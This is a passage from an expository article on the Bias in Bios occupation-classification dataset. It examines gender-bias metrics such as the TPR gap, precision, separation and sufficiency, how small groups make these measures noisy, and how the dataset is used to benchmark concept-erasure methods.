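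They applied this measure to several methods for making classifiers fairer. The simplest method leaves the classifier unchanged and sets a separate confidence threshold for each gender. Adversarial training penalises the classifier if a second model can infer a person's gender from the classifier's predictions.

| Classifier and method | RMS gap | Social norm bias | Same, without job-related words |
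|---|---|---|---|
| Word occurrence, separate thresholds | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word occurrence, adversarial training | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Word embeddings, separate thresholds | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Word embeddings, adversarial training | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| BERT, separate thresholds | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

Using separate thresholds for women and men eliminates the RMS gap but leaves social norm bias unchanged, because it doesn't change the order of people within each group. Suppose a classifier is 70%, 50% and 30% confident that three women are surgeons, and the threshold is 60%. It classifies only the first woman as a surgeon. Lowering the threshold for women to 45% adds the second, which may close the gap with men. But if the third woman ranked below the others because her biography mentions a women's college, the new threshold doesn't change her rank.

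By contrast, adversarial training produced the lowest social norm bias of any method for both older classifiers but also the largest RMS gap, so ranking the methods by RMS gap alone would put it last.

The score of 0.85 measures how closely the pattern follows the gender balance of occupations, not how many women the classifier misses. Some gendered words are also legitimate evidence about a job. "Computer" leans slightly masculine in these biographies, but a classifier can reasonably use it to recognise software engineers. Cheng and Mackey therefore repeated the test using only words that were not unusually common in the occupation. With word embeddings the score was still 0.60, but with BERT it fell from 0.46 to about zero, so job-related words may explain nearly all of BERT's apparent bias. The filter kept only about 40% of words and may also have removed some real bias. The evidence for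 social norm bias is therefore much stronger for the older classifiers than for BERT.

### People the classifier wrongly includes

The TPR covers only people who are in an occupation. A recruiter searching for nurses also sees people whom the classifier wrongly labels as nurses. Precision, the share of people labelled as nurses who really are nurses, accounts for these errors.

Orgad and Belinkov showed how much the results of the two measures can differ. They trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and tested it on the original test data and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. They made one version by repeating biographies (oversampling) and the other by removing some (subsampling). The first two rows of the table give the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women in the training data.

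| Measure | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The TPR correlation barely moved, while the precision correlation reversed, although only the change to −0.89 was statistically significant. An invented example shows why this happens. A dataset has 1,000 female nurses and 100 male ones. A classifier finds 900 of the women and 80 of the men, and wrongly labels 100 women and 20 men in other occupations as nurses. Its precision is 90% for women and 80% for men. Removing 900 of the female nurses balances the groups. The classifier then finds 90 of the remaining 100 but still mislabels the 100 women in other occupations, so its precision for women drops to 47%, while the TPRs stay at 90% and 80%.

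This is a good argument for the TPR gap, which measures how the classifier treats actual nurses, regardless of how many are in the test data. But the gap doesn't show that, in the balanced group, more than half of the women the classifier labels as nurses have another job.

The last two rows show broader fairness measures, for which higher values mean more bias. Separation measures how much predictions depend on gender among people with the same occupation. Sufficiency measures the difference in how informative a prediction is for women and men. Balancing the data made the same classifier look much fairer by separation. By sufficiency, it looked either fairer or far less fair, depending on how the researchers balanced the data. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test data, which makes sense for studying what a model has learned. But a recruiter's candidates won't be balanced, so the original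 proportions are better for estimating precision in practice.

A remedy can also improve one measure while worsening another. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* changed every first name to Camille and made the gendered words all male or all female. The retrained classifiers labelled more women as surgeons. This reduced the TPR gap against female surgeons but increased the precision gap against them, since more of the women labelled as surgeons were not surgeons.

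### Small groups and chance

Some TPR gaps are calculated from very few people. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) has a table of the number of women and men in each occupation, which gives only 289 male dietitians after swapping its gender columns. The columns appear to be reversed, because the table gives 17,263 male nurses and 1,738 female ones, while Orgad and Belinkov report that 90.8% of nurses are women. Swapping the columns makes the two sources agree.

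About 72 of those men would be in a test set containing a quarter of the data. If a classifier recognises half of them, the standard error of its TPR is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 72) ≈ 0.059

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 38% to 62%, about 12 percentage points either way. The same test set has over 900 female dietitians, so they add little uncertainty, and the margin for the gap is also about 12 points. Interior designers, paralegals, yoga teachers, DJs and rappers all have even fewer people of one gender.

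These errors don't cancel out in the RMS gap, because squaring makes every chance difference positive. With the dataset's group sizes, a classifier whose true recognition rate is 70% for both women and men in every occupation would still have an RMS gap of nearly 4 points by chance. This hardly affects the 18.4-point gap that Ravfogel and colleagues found for BERT, but the difference between two debiasing methods that score 5 and 6 points could easily be noise.

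Smaller samples make the TPR gap less reliable. *Are fairness metric scores enough* drew 50 samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and trained a classifier on each. Most of the TPR gaps for surgeons favoured men, but at 10,000 and 20,000 biographies some favoured women. A sample of 10,000 contained 51 female surgeons, of whom about 15 were in the test portion, which gives a margin of error of roughly 25 points, so some reversals are unsurprising. Because the test sets shrank along with the training sets, the experiment can't show how much of the instability came from the classifiers themselves.

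For small samples, the researchers suggest using group parity, which compares the share of all women whom the classifier labels as surgeons with the share of all men. They found that it varied much less. But only about 1% of the women in the dataset are surgeons, so the share of women labeled as surgeons has little room to vary. Group parity also reflects the actual difference between the shares of women and men who are surgeons. About 5% of the men are surgeons, so a classifier that made no mistakes would still have a gap of about 4 points.

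A better response is to keep the TPR and account for the size of the group. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) propose a test that compares a small group's score with the range of scores it would probably get if the classifier treated it like a larger reference group. Suppose a classifier recognises 70% of male rappers, and the test set has only about 35 female rappers. Their TPR would usually fall between about 55% and 85% even if the classifier treated them the same as men, so a result of 60% would be weak evidence of bias. They also propose using data from other groups to make a small group's estimates more stable, though this could hide a real gap by making the groups look more alike.

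### A standard test for concept erasure

Researchers still use Bias in Bios to test concept erasure, which changes a model's internal representations so that other programs can't recover an attribute such as gender from them. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, tested their erasure method on Bias in Bios alone. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used it alongside two sets of social media posts and described all three as common benchmarks for erasure.

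The two other datasets add race, but the main objection to the gender labels also applies to them. They treat race as binary, based on whether a post is in African-American or Standard American English. As with pronouns and gender, this uses a feature of the text as a proxy for a person's identity.

Gender is hard to erase from these biographies. Jourdan and colleagues replaced first names and explicitly gendered words, then trained RoBERTa to predict gender from the remaining text, with about 90% accuracy. De-Arteaga and colleagues had reached only about two-thirds, but they used older classifiers and balanced the data so that occupation gave no clue to gender.

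By the corrected counts from Prost and colleagues, guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation would be right 62.7% of the time, compared with 53.9% for always guessing "man". If a program can recover everyone's occupation from a model's representations, it can also predict gender with at least 62.7% accuracy. Removing all gender information must therefore remove some occupation information.

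The same counts imply that complete erasure limits accuracy to about 90%. Even an otherwise perfect classifier would have to mislabel at least 23% of the women, or about 10% of everyone, to give women and men the same mix of predicted occupations.

That limit is higher than the accuracy of most actual classifiers on this task, so complete erasure could in principle reduce their accuracy very little. Akbari and colleagues came close to this with representations from the language model DeepSeek. Their method, guided by occupation labels, reduced gender prediction to chance while occupation accuracy fell only slightly. It fell more with BERT. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy from erasure therefore depends on how a model represents gender and occupation, rather than on the link between them in the data.

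Complete erasure can also conflict with equal TPRs. In Bias in Bios, 9.4% of the women are nurses but only 0.8% of the men. If a classifier's predictions don't depend on gender, it must label the same share of women and men as nurses. It then has to miss most of the female nurses, or label many men with other jobs as nurses. So a good erasure score is not evidence that a classifier treats female and male nurses equally well.

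### Results on other text

Prost and colleagues provide a good example of what Bias in Bios can reveal. They tested a well-known method that removes gender from the embeddings of neutral words but keeps it in words such as "he" and "she". The method had worked on tests of analogies and stereotypes, but on Bias in Bios it increased the average TPR gap from 9.1 to 11.9 points. Removing gender from every word reduced the gap to 6.9 points, with almost no loss of accuracy.

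Prost and colleagues' explanation is that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and that small gender associations in these words had partly masked the clear signal from the pronouns. Removing those associations made the pronouns easier to use. The effect could well be different in text with fewer pronouns. They also noticed that the words in these biographies lean more male overall than those in other large datasets, and they wanted to repeat the work on other data.

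Orgad and Belinkov tested one kind of transfer directly. They measured how easily another program could extract gender from the internal representations of occupation classifiers trained with various debiasing methods. When they measured this on Bias in Bios, it correlated fairly well with the classifiers' sufficiency scores on the same dataset, with an r² of 0.567 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would be none). When they measured it on the constructed sentences of WinoBias, the r² was only 0.025.

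The 0.567 was the highest of nine results. For the TPR gap, the r² on Bias in Bios was 0.304 or 0.449, depending on how the occupations were combined, and on WinoBias it was close to zero. Researchers therefore can't assume that a measurement of gender information in one kind of text predicts a model's bias in another. The WinoBias result doesn't undermine the results on Bias in Bios, because WinoBias sentences are very different from biographies.

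The usual defence of relying on one dataset is that a shared test makes methods comparable, which is a real advantage. Akbari and colleagues ran earlier methods on the same data, so they could show that even after the best of them was applied, gender could still be predicted 14 points above chance from a version of BERT trained for the occupation task.

Results from papers that use the same dataset still may not be fairly comparable. Prost and colleagues average the TPR gaps, Orgad and Belinkov add them up, and others report the RMS gap. Comparisons of accuracy can also mislead. Cheng and Mackey give accuracies of 88% to 98% for the older classifiers and about 85% for BERT, but the older figures are averages over 28 separate yes-or-no classifiers, while BERT had to choose among all 28 occupations.

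Orgad and Belinkov suggest measuring one metric on several datasets, then repeating this with other metrics. Akbari and colleagues offer another improvement by plotting occupation accuracy against gender accuracy throughout the erasure process and averaging five runs. Their curves show how much occupation accuracy each method loses at every level of erasure, whereas a single final score can make a method look better simply because it stopped earlier.
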